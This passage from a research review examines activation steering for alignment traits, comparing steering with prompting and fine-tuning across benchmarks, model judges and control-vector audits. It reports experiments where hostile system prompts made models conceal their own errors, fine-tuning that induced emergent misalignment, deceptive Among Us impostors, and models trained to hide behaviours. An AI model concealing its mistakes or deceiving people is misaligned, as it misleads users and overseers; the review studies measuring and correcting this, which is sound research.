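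None of these studies built both kinds of vector for one model and tested them on the same open questions. That experiment would show directly how much the vector's source matters. The evidence so far suggests that steering can strongly affect written answers, but that a good multiple-choice result is a poor guide to whether a particular vector and strength will do so.

### Restoring honesty and compassion

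Most of these studies showed that steering could push a model towards a behaviour. To support an alignment claim, steering must also make a model behave better when something is pushing it to behave badly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, and reported the strongest positive results of the studies discussed here.

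The tests used hostile system prompts that told the model either to conceal its own mistakes or to be cold towards people in distress. In the honesty test, the model had supposedly made a specific error in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asked about it. Omitting or denying the error counted as dishonest. Steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion while the hostile prompt stayed in place.

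The researchers built the vectors by having each model answer 50 training prompts under both good and hostile instructions. They averaged the activations over each answer and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier supplies a direction, which for Llama was close to the CAA direction, and a boundary between activations that look honest and those that look dishonest.

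Write ρ for a token's position along the direction and m for the boundary. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Fixed steering** adds the same amount to every token, as CAA does.
- **Target steering** changes only the tokens with ρ below m, and moves them all to the same point, μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good training answers.
- **Mirror steering** also changes only the tokens below m, but adds 2α(m − ρ), so a token moves further the more dishonest it looks. With α = 1, it lands as far above the boundary as it was below.

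Suppose the boundary is at 0 and three tokens are at −1, −0.1 and 1. Fixed steering with a push of 3 moves them to 2, 2.9 and 4, even though the last one needed no correction. Target steering towards 3 gives 3, 3 and 1. It leaves the last token unchanged but moves the second a long way, although it was already close to the boundary. Mirror steering with α = 1 gives 1, 0.1 and 1, so the second token hardly moves.

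The tests used much greater strengths. For honesty, target steering used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. Single tokens vary more than averages over whole answers, so the target is less unusual for a token than this figure implies, but steering this strong is still far from "making the activations look honest".

A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty or compassion score while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. The table shows the results for Llama. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

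| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU change | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Hostile prompt, fixed steering | 75 | 89 | about −13 | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Hostile prompt, target steering | 77 | 87 | about −16 | 75 | 91 | about −4 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror steering | 62 | 89 | about −3 | 71 | 95 | about 0 |

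All three methods restored most of the compassion and between 55% and 77% of the honesty that the hostile prompt had removed. The two that restored the most honesty lowered MMLU scores by 13 and 16 points. Mirror steering lowered them much less but restored the least honesty. On Qwen, target and mirror steering lowered MMLU scores by no more than about 2.5 points, and both worked well for compassion. But mirror steering raised Qwen's honesty score only from 31 to 54, compared with a normal score of 94.

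Target steering did so much damage on Llama because the activations for ordinary exam questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method classified them as dishonest and pushed them to the distant target. This hardly happened on Qwen, where target steering for honesty lost only about 0.6 points. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the honesty scores.

Most of the gain in honesty came from steering the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama wrote, honesty reached about 40 with each of the three methods, compared with 24 without steering. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the hostile instruction before the model begins to write. If that is right, the main result shows that steering can counteract an instruction to lie, but it is weaker evidence about a model that is dishonest for some other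 reason.

The single-answer scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers swept all the layers and many strengths and don't describe using separate validation prompts to choose among them. But they kept the chosen settings for most of the later tests, including those on longer conversations. In those conversations, a second copy of the same model played the user, and the hostile prompt remained active throughout. In 20 honesty scenarios, the user asked about a different part of the concealed failure in each of five turns. In 40 compassion scenarios, the user sought support over ten turns.

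All three methods kept honesty and compassion high for the whole conversation, and honesty came close to its level under a good prompt. But with fixed steering for compassion, answers became less coherent and more repetitive as the conversation went on, which a single-turn test would have missed. The share of four-token sequences repeated within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Mirror steering produced the least repetition.

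Herbster and colleagues also applied the honesty vector to dishonesty with other causes. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and 75.5% with mirror steering. In a version of the game Among Us, in which impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and 80% with mirror steering. The vector also helped an automated investigator find behaviours that researchers had trained models to hide, raising the share it found from 42–44% to 83–91%.

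These tests go well beyond the original prompts, which makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a quirk of the training data. In Among Us, the 95% under target steering is less convincing than the 80% under mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute the results to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. But target steering lowered this model's MMLU score by about 16 points, so its impostors may have lost because they played badly. Mirror steering lowered the score by only about 3 points, so honesty is a better explanation for its result.

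The final test shows that steering can make a model score higher on honesty without making it aligned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which also made it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target and mirror steering raised the score to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively, higher than before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

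### Model judges and broken text

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so all the studies that had models write freely used a model judge for most or all of the scoring. The researcher gives the judge a question, the steered model's answer and a rubric, and the judge returns a score. On Im and Li's corrigibility rubric, for example, an answer scores 0 if it shows no willingness to be corrected and 10 if it strongly welcomes correction.

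The meaning of a score depends on the rubric and scale, which differ so much between studies that a one-point gain in one is not comparable with a one-point gain in another. Herbster and colleagues gave their honesty judge a record of what the model had done, so it could mark down an answer that sounded candid but left out a mistake. Hundia and colleagues changed the usual scale for corrigibility, myopia and survival instinct to run from −5 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 10, an off-topic answer and an answer that firmly resists correction might both get a 0. On the new scale, the off-topic answer gets 0 and the resistant one gets −5.

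Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, which can mislead judges. Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge scoring hallucination may give nonsense a high score, since nonsense does contain unsupported statements. A judge scoring refusal could make a similar mistake, because a garbled reply doesn't do what the user asked. In both cases, the score would rise with the steering strength even though the vector was only damaging the model.

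A separate score for coherence guards against this mistake. Hundia and colleagues had their judge rate fluency from 0 to 2 and kept only settings where at least roughly nine in ten answers were passable or better. They took the rubric from AxBench, a large steering benchmark that builds fluency into one combined score. Keeping the scores separate makes it easier to tell what went wrong, because an average of 50 could come from fluent answers that don't show the behaviour or from incoherent answers that seem to show it.

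A steered model can write coherent text and still be much worse at following instructions, so a coherence score can't replace tests of other abilities. Herbster and colleagues also tested steering against a hostile prompt that told the model to insult people. Fixed steering at a strength of 3 raised Llama's score for avoiding toxicity from 19.6 to 85.0, and the text stayed grammatical and on topic, with a coherence score of 90.5. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary requests, the model steered at the same strength but at a nearby layer won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss.

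### Checking judges against people

If a judge rates every answer one point too high, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts the unsteered score from the steered one. But steering can bias the comparison if it changes something that affects the judge, such as the length or tone of the answers. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion tests, strong fixed steering lengthened Llama's answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. If a judge tends to rate long answers as more caring, some of the gain would come from length alone.

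Herbster and colleagues checked their judge's scores for individual answers against other measures. They had the judge compare pairs of answers, measured how similar the steered answers were to normal ones using numerical representations of the text, and measured how probable the steered answers were under the unsteered model. These checks mostly favoured the same layers and strengths, which is reassuring about which settings work best. But the paired comparisons used the same judge, and no human raters took part. Similarity is also a weak test of honesty, because an answer that admits a mistake and one that denies it can share most of their words.

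Raj lists the lack of human ratings as a limitation. Hundia and colleagues read some of the scored answers themselves and found the judge reliable, but did not report how often they agreed with it.

*SteerCheck* compared a judge with people as part of a larger audit of whether steering effects come from the intended concept. The study used 64 facts and two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each fact had two prompts, one from a user who had it wrong and one from a user who had it right. A vector that makes a model more truthful should help it correct the first user without making it contradict the second. A vector that merely makes the model disagreeable would also improve the score with the first user, so the test needs both prompts.

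Three people independently rated 1,368 answers, including ones written with the vector added, with it subtracted and without steering. They agreed on whether each answer was true. The plan, fixed in advance, required the share of correct answers to rise for mistaken users and to fall by no more than 10 percentage points for users who were right, each at a one-sided confidence level of 99%.

| Model | Change with mistaken users | 99% lower bound | Change with correct users | 99% lower bound | Both conditions |
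|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points | +4.7 | +3.1 points | −6.3 | Met |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points | −9.4 | 0.0 points | 0.0 | Not met |

With steering, DeepSeek corrected mistaken users on 11 more of the 64 facts, and Qwen on only one more. The human ratings therefore support the claim that steering improved factual correction in DeepSeek, but they do not support that claim for Qwen.

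A test that scored fixed answer choices for the same facts had given the opposite result. The vector improved Qwen's performance with mistaken users and maintained it with correct ones. In DeepSeek, it raised the score with mistaken users but lowered it with correct users, as if the model had become more inclined to disagree. A researcher who relied on the answer choices would have picked the wrong model as the success, at least for written answers.

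The automatic judge, Gemma 3 27B, failed the check because its macro-F1 against the human ratings was 0.562, below the 0.80 required in the plan. The F1 score for a category is high only if the judge finds most of the answers that belong in it and rarely includes ones that don't. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, weighting every category equally, however rare. The judge scored 0.405 on the truth of the answers alone.

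Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The raters found 1,141 of the answers correct, 146 false, 34 mixed and 47 impossible to settle. A judge that called every answer correct would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 over those four categories would be only about 0.23, because it would miss every false or mixed answer, the ones that matter most in a test of truthfulness. Gemma's F1 score was zero for at least one of the main categories.

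*SteerCheck* therefore based its conclusions about the two models on the human ratings and treated the judge's labels as exploratory. This result comes from one judge on one task, so it doesn't show that the stronger or differently instructed judges in the other studies were equally unreliable. The study also cut answers off at 64 tokens, and nearly all reached that limit. The raters found all but one answer coherent, so their agreement doesn't show how well people or judges recognise incoherent text.

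Most steering studies can run the same kind of check, because people need to rate only a sample of the answers. The sample should include answers from every condition, especially strong steering settings, where the text is most likely to break down. It also needs enough examples of the rare categories to show whether the judge can recognise them. A few hundred ratings would show whether the judge's errors are small enough, and similar enough with and without steering, for the reported gain to be real.

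## Large benchmarks and comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Many of the results so far rest on a few dozen questions per behaviour, so chance could explain the smaller effects. Most also compare a steered model only with the same model without steering, but a developer could instead write a better prompt or fine-tune the model. Several benchmarks published since 2025 address both problems. On the best known, prompting at first beat the steering methods by a wide margin. A few newer methods have since outperformed prompting, but in the broadest test so far they did more damage to the model's other behaviour.

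### What a larger test adds

Suppose a steered model gives the desired answer to about half of the test questions. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5, the margin is 14 percentage points for 50 questions, 4.4 points for 500 and 2 points for 2,500. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

A comparison becomes more precise if the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions. If steering corrects b answers out of n and spoils c, the score changes by (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

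1.96 × √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n)

Suppose a model scores 50% without steering and 56% with it. If each score came from a different set of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 6.2 points, so chance could explain the gain. If both scores came from the same 500 questions, and steering corrected 40 answers and spoiled 10, the margin would be 2.7 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gain. Using the same questions helps here because most answers stayed the same. If steering had corrected 140 answers and spoiled 110, the margin would again be 6.2 points.

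A benchmark can be large in one respect, such as the number of questions, and small in others, such as the number of behaviours, models or prompt styles. More questions about sycophancy give a more precise estimate for sycophancy, but only for the model and question style tested. Finding out whether the same steering method works for honesty requires testing more behaviours. A claim about language models in general requires testing more models, and a claim about everyday use requires prompts written in many styles.

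A large number of answers can also be less informative than it looks, because answers about the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a benchmark might have 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 behaviours. If answers about the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 2,500 answers then give about as much precision as 833 independent ones, and the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points instead of 2.

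### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, with 500 concepts and five scored answers per concept for each method. Each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary, usually unrelated instructions. The concepts came from a public list of features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many components with only a few active at once, found these features, and a language model labelled them.

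The comparison covered three kinds of method:

- **Prompting.** A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained all of the model's weights, or used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights, or LoReFT, which trains small changes to the activations.
- **Steering.** The methods included DiffMean, which takes the difference between average activations with and without the concept, as CAA does, but over whole responses. Others used sparse-autoencoder features or classifier directions. ReFT-r1 trains a vector to make the desired responses more likely.

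Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept. The steered model answered ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to compute the reported score.

A model judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (R) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

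3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

or zero if any rating is zero. Suppose an answer clearly mentions the bridge (2), only loosely addresses the request (1) and reads well (2). Its score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent answer that talks about the bridge and ignores the request scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

Averaged over two layers in each of two models, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, while DiffMean scored 0.239 and the sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.165. The fine-tuning methods fell in between, with 0.741 for LoReFT, 0.676 for full fine-tuning (tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts) and 0.615 for LoRA. LoReFT leaves the model's weights frozen, so it could equally count as steering. That would narrow the gap between steering and prompting, but prompting would still have the highest average.

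AxBench is further evidence that a direction can identify a concept well but steer badly. A linear classifier scored 0.940 at recognising text that contained the concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was nearly the best result. When Wu and colleagues steered with the classifier's direction, its steering score was 0.098.

### Methods that overtook prompting

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. They used labelled posts from Stack Exchange forums to match sparse-autoencoder features to topics. This raised the features' score close to LoRA's, but prompting still scored higher. Their objection to the baseline has some force for measuring how well a direction captures a concept. But a developer who wants a certain behaviour can always write a prompt, and Jørgensen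 and Hansen accept that the comparison matters for practical use.

Three newer methods have beaten prompting on AxBench's own score. HyperSteer, from 2025, trains a second network that produces a steering vector from a written description of the concept. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took prompting itself as the model to copy. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while most steering methods push every token equally. Their method, A-PSR, therefore uses

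h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

at every layer, where w and b are learned numbers that set how much of the vector v each token receives. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations resemble those that a steering prompt produces.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network called FLAS that takes a description of the concept as input and moves each activation in three small steps, recalculating the direction at each step. All the scores below come from tests at layer 20 on concepts used in training, although A-PSR and the fine-tuning methods also changed other layers.

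| Method | Source | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Wu and colleagues | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | Jin and colleagues | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | Heyman and Vandeputte | 0.871 | 1.120 |
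| FLAS | Jin and colleagues | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token explains only a small part of A-PSR's lead over DiffMean. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors in the same way and added them at every layer, the scores were 0.783 and 1.053. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the vectors to imitate prompts and from steering at every layer. A-PSR had an advantage over prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant.

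FLAS also works on concepts that were not in its training data. On these it scored 1.015 with the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.113 with the 9-billion-parameter model, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting, while HyperSteer dropped to 0.608 and 0.934. FLAS's lead over prompting is large on the smaller model but only 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.968 to 1.060 for FLAS's score on the smaller model, about 0.046 either side. If the score on the larger model is about as uncertain, showing whether FLAS is ahead there would require a paired comparison, concept by concept.

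### SteerScope and the cost of stronger steering

AxBench's score covers only two side effects, lower relevance and lower fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured many more in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Their benchmark, SteerScope, applies 15 metrics to 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. One metric measures how strongly the answers express the concept. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

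Yang and colleagues combined the side effects by dividing the loss on each of the eleven metrics by that metric's range and averaging the results, with improvements counted as negative losses. A loss of 0.4 in relevance, which is scored from 0 to 2, counts as 0.20. An average of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12% of the range on all eleven metrics, or 44% on three and none on the other eight.

On both models and at every strength tested, whenever an activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, it also had a larger combined side effect. At its best overall strength, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but has larger side effects, so the choice between them depends on how large a side effect a developer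 will accept.

The next table comes from SteerScope's language test, which used 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept. The gains and losses compare the steered model with the unsteered model on English instructions. The last column gives the share of the overall gain that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain | Kept in other languages |
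|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 88% |

DiffMean is the closest of these methods to CAA, which produced much of the evidence in the alignment papers. DiffMean's concept gain was between a third and two fifths of prompting's, and it lost more relevance and fluency than prompting did.

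The wording of the prompt also matters. Yang and colleagues tried a fixed one-line instruction to answer with content related to the concept even if it made no sense. On the larger model, this raised the concept rating by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51. A careless prompt can therefore reduce relevance more than a good steering method does, and the result of comparing steering with a single prompt may depend mostly on that prompt.

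The amount of training data can also change which method does better. In the table, A-PSR, trained on 144 examples per concept, had a larger overall gain than prompting. In a separate test with only 24 examples, prompting did better on both models, with 0.79 versus 0.63 on the smaller and 1.06 versus 0.91 on the larger.

Someone who cares mainly about jailbreaks would not weight all eleven metrics in the combined score equally. Yang and colleagues recalculated the score with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, more than 99.8% of them produced no method that beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The conclusion is therefore robust for a developer who cares about side effects in general, but less so if one concern outweighs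 the rest.

SteerScope may underrate some methods. FLAS gained less overall than prompting did, but Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts. Jin and colleagues found that it overtook prompting on new concepts only when the training set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, so the smaller training set probably explains part of the difference. SteerScope also doesn't include every recent method. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that much of the damage from one type of steering occurs because the vector draws attention heads away from the tokens that matter most for the task. Removing the parts of the vector that do this cut the loss of general ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. This is a large improvement over ordinary steering, but it doesn't show how the method compares with prompting.

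The judge is another source of uncertainty. SteerScope reuses AxBench's rating instructions, which Wu and colleagues had checked against the ratings of five people, who each rated 30 answers. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 among the people themselves. The judge is roughly as good as one more human rater, but the human raters agreed with each other only moderately.

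### More specific targets and more languages

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering at three levels of detail. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts covering personality, sentiment and language style, with 30 test questions for each. At the broadest level, the model should express a trait such as autonomy. At the middle level, it should express the trait in a particular way, for example by presenting decisions as its own. At the most specific level, it has to use a particular word, such as "self-authored".

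Prompting scored about 3 out of 4 at every level on Gemma 2 9B, while DiffMean fell from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the most specific. A vector that makes a model sound more independent evidently works poorly for making it use a given word.

Steering did much better on broad personality traits, which are closer to alignment traits than most of AxBench's concepts. The table shows the overall scores for these eight traits, on a scale from 0 to 4.

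| Model | Instruction only | Instruction with three examples | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.76 | 3.15 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 3.25 | 2.58 |

DiffMean matched or slightly beat a plain instruction on all three models. When the prompt also included three examples, prompting clearly beat DiffMean on Qwen and Llama. The prompt with examples is the fairer comparison because the vectors were derived from 70 training questions per concept.

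*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares steering methods with prompting for making a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 open questions in each of 32 languages. The questions are translations of one another, so researchers can compare languages on the same content. The language of an answer is easier to verify than a trait such as honesty, but successfully steering a model to answer in Swahili provides no evidence about whether its answers are honest.

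### From topics to alignment traits

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that AxBench's concepts often concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Its task is to insert a topic, which a model can easily do when told to. Honesty is different, because an honest answer doesn't have to mention honesty and a dishonest model may ignore an instruction to be honest. So neither AxBench nor FLAS's high score shows whether prompting or steering is the better way to make a model honest.

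Heyman and Vandeputte tested sycophancy, hallucination and "evil", traits that matter more for alignment. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the answers showed each trait. A-PSR averaged 92.5 out of 100 on Llama 3.2 3B (against 91.5 for prompting), 96.4 on Llama 3.1 8B (against 95.7) and 83.9 on Qwen2.5 7B (against 71.6). DiffMean at a single layer scored only 29 to 35.

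These results show that a trained steering method can match prompting on such traits. But the experiment made the models more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination, and a vector that adds a fault at one strength may not remove it when subtracted. The test also had only 20 questions per trait, each sampled ten times. That gave 200 answers, but repeated answers to one question reveal little about how the model would respond to others.

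The fine-tuning baselines in AxBench are also narrow, since each is trained on 72 responses that mention one concept. Developers who fine-tune a model for alignment use far more data and reward a wide range of good behaviour, so outperforming LoRA on AxBench does not show that a steering method outperforms alignment training.

The models are also small, mostly between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting's AxBench score rose from 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.075 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's rose only from 0.509 to 0.630. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, which could make prompting harder to beat.

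### Adjustable strength and ignored prompts

A developer can adjust the strength of steering continuously, but can adjust a prompt only with words such as "slightly" and "much". An average score doesn't capture this practical advantage. Yang and colleagues consider it the main reason steering remains useful, since steering can push a concept further than their standard prompt did.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, show how imprecise prompting can be. They asked models to rewrite each of 64 texts in 32 ways, such as making it slightly more formal and much shorter, and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. With Llama 3.1 70B, the typical error in the size of the change was 46% of the requested amount, partly because "slightly" is vague.

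The rewrites also changed attributes that nobody had asked to change. For example, when Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it tended to make the text more formal too. The typical angle between the requested and actual changes, represented as vectors with one dimension per attribute, was about 46 degrees. Changing the prompt wording did not solve the problem. Choosing the best of many rewrites helped but took a lot of computation, and fine-tuning reduced the errors without removing the side effects.

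Prompting therefore has side effects too, and a fair comparison has to measure them for both methods. The study did not test activation steering, so it doesn't show that a steering vector would be more precise. A numerical strength setting, such as 0.5, is useful only if it changes the model's behaviour by a predictable amount.

There is stronger evidence that steering helps when a model doesn't follow its prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas, which a script can check without a model judge. They compared the instruction alone with the instruction plus a single-layer version of their method.

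| Model | Followed, prompt alone | Followed, prompt and steering | Coherence, prompt alone | Coherence, prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Steering succeeded in about half to two thirds of the cases where the prompt had failed, though it made the output of the three weaker models less coherent. Testing steering only as an alternative to prompting would miss this benefit, because a developer can use both.

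For alignment, the most relevant case is a prompt that works against the developer. Herbster and colleagues found that steering can restore much of the honesty that a hostile system prompt removes. But an honest prompt made Llama more honest than any of their steering methods did, so a developer who controls the whole prompt would do better to write one. Steering is more useful when someone else can add text that overrides the developer's instructions.

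## Experiments with control directions

When a vector labelled "honesty" makes a model's answers more honest, the cause may be the concept of honesty or simply the size of the change to the model's activations. Researchers test this by steering the model with control directions, which are comparison vectors that lack the intended concept or keep only part of what went into the real vector. If the controls change the answers as much as the real vector does, there is no reason to attribute the effect to honesty.

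Comparing a steered model only with the unsteered model is not sufficient, because steering in a random direction can also change the model's behavior. Often the effect is small. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. When two random directions defined the plane, five of the six models showed little or no steering effect. But random vectors can also have a large and consistent effect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), steering vectors raised the average rating that Gemma 3 12B gave as a judge from 3.44 to 4.61 in one test and from 3.48 to 3.82 in another. Ten sets of random vectors with the same lengths lowered the rating every time in both tests, to between 1.80 and 2.80.

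### Three kinds of control

The direction audit in *SteerCheck* used three kinds of control, each of which shares more with the real vector than the one before.

The simplest control direction is a random vector. Because activation space has thousands of dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly at right angles to the steering vector being tested.

A stricter control is a random vector inside the main activation subspace. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, so a fully random vector mostly pushes them along directions in which they barely vary. The researchers found the eight directions with the most variation and drew random mixtures of them.

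The strictest control direction is a label-flipped vector. It is calculated in the same way as the CAA vector and from the same pairs of examples, but the positive and negative labels within each pair are swapped with a probability of one half. The layer and the averaging also stay the same, so only the consistent link between the labels and the behaviour should disappear.

A weak control can make an ordinary result look remarkable. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and in GPT-2 their errors changed the predictions far more than random perturbations of equal length did, which researchers had called pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) replaced the random perturbations with ones that varied in the same way as real activations. Most of the gap disappeared, although the result differed between layers.

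### Matching the size of the push

For a fair comparison, the real vector and the controls should disturb the model equally. Many studies give them equal length, but a model responds much more to movement in some directions than in others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, argue that the cost of a push is how far it moves the model's predictions. KL divergence measures this directly. For small steps it is approximately

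κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where κ is the KL divergence, c is the steering strength and v is the vector. F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the predictions are to small movements in each direction. The product vᵀFv is a single number, which is large if the later layers respond strongly to v and close to zero if they mostly ignore it.

Suppose vᵀFv is 0.08 for a real vector and 0.02 for a random vector of the same length. At a strength of 1, the real vector gives a KL divergence of 0.04 and the random one gives 0.01. Because the formula squares the strength, doubling the random vector's strength raises its KL divergence to 0.04.

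Differences of this kind are common in real models. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the formula predicted the measured KL divergence closely. The models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. At equal length, mean-difference vectors like those in CAA had 90% more effect on the output than random vectors. KL divergence grows with the square of this effect, so the real vector would disturb the predictions roughly 3.6 times as much as a random control of the same length, which biases the comparison in the real vector's favor.

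Li and colleagues' comparison with a random direction had this problem. By the formula, the random direction needed about 3.7 times the strength to disturb the model as much as the truthful vector did.

Once two vectors produce equal KL divergence, the remaining difference in their effects depends on how much of the change in predictions goes towards the target behaviour. An attribution experiment needs to isolate this difference. The match holds only for the prompts used to measure it, so two vectors that change predictions equally on neutral text may change them by different amounts on the test questions.

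### The SteerCheck audit

The main experiment in *SteerCheck* tested a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, applied at layer 28. The researchers preregistered the tests and thresholds. They drew 960 control vectors, 320 of each of three kinds. For every vector, they searched for a strength that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the effect on sycophancy.

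They then measured how much each vector changed the logit difference between the non-sycophantic and sycophantic answers, averaged over 128 items. The real vector raised this difference by 4.23.

| Controls | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that matched or beat the real vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
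| Random, main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Label-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real vector exceeded the 95th percentile of all three groups of control vectors. The preregistered threshold was stricter and required an adjusted p-value below 0.01. The real vector met this threshold against both kinds of random vector but narrowly missed it against the label-flipped vectors.

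The plan also included a test of the items on which steering did worst, because a good average can hide harm to a minority of items. The test used the seventh-smallest effect among the 128 items, roughly the 5th percentile. This was −1.50 for the real vector, and the test failed against all three groups, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97, so the overall verdict was negative. The researchers had not established how large an advantage this test could detect, so the failure doesn't show that the vector had none.

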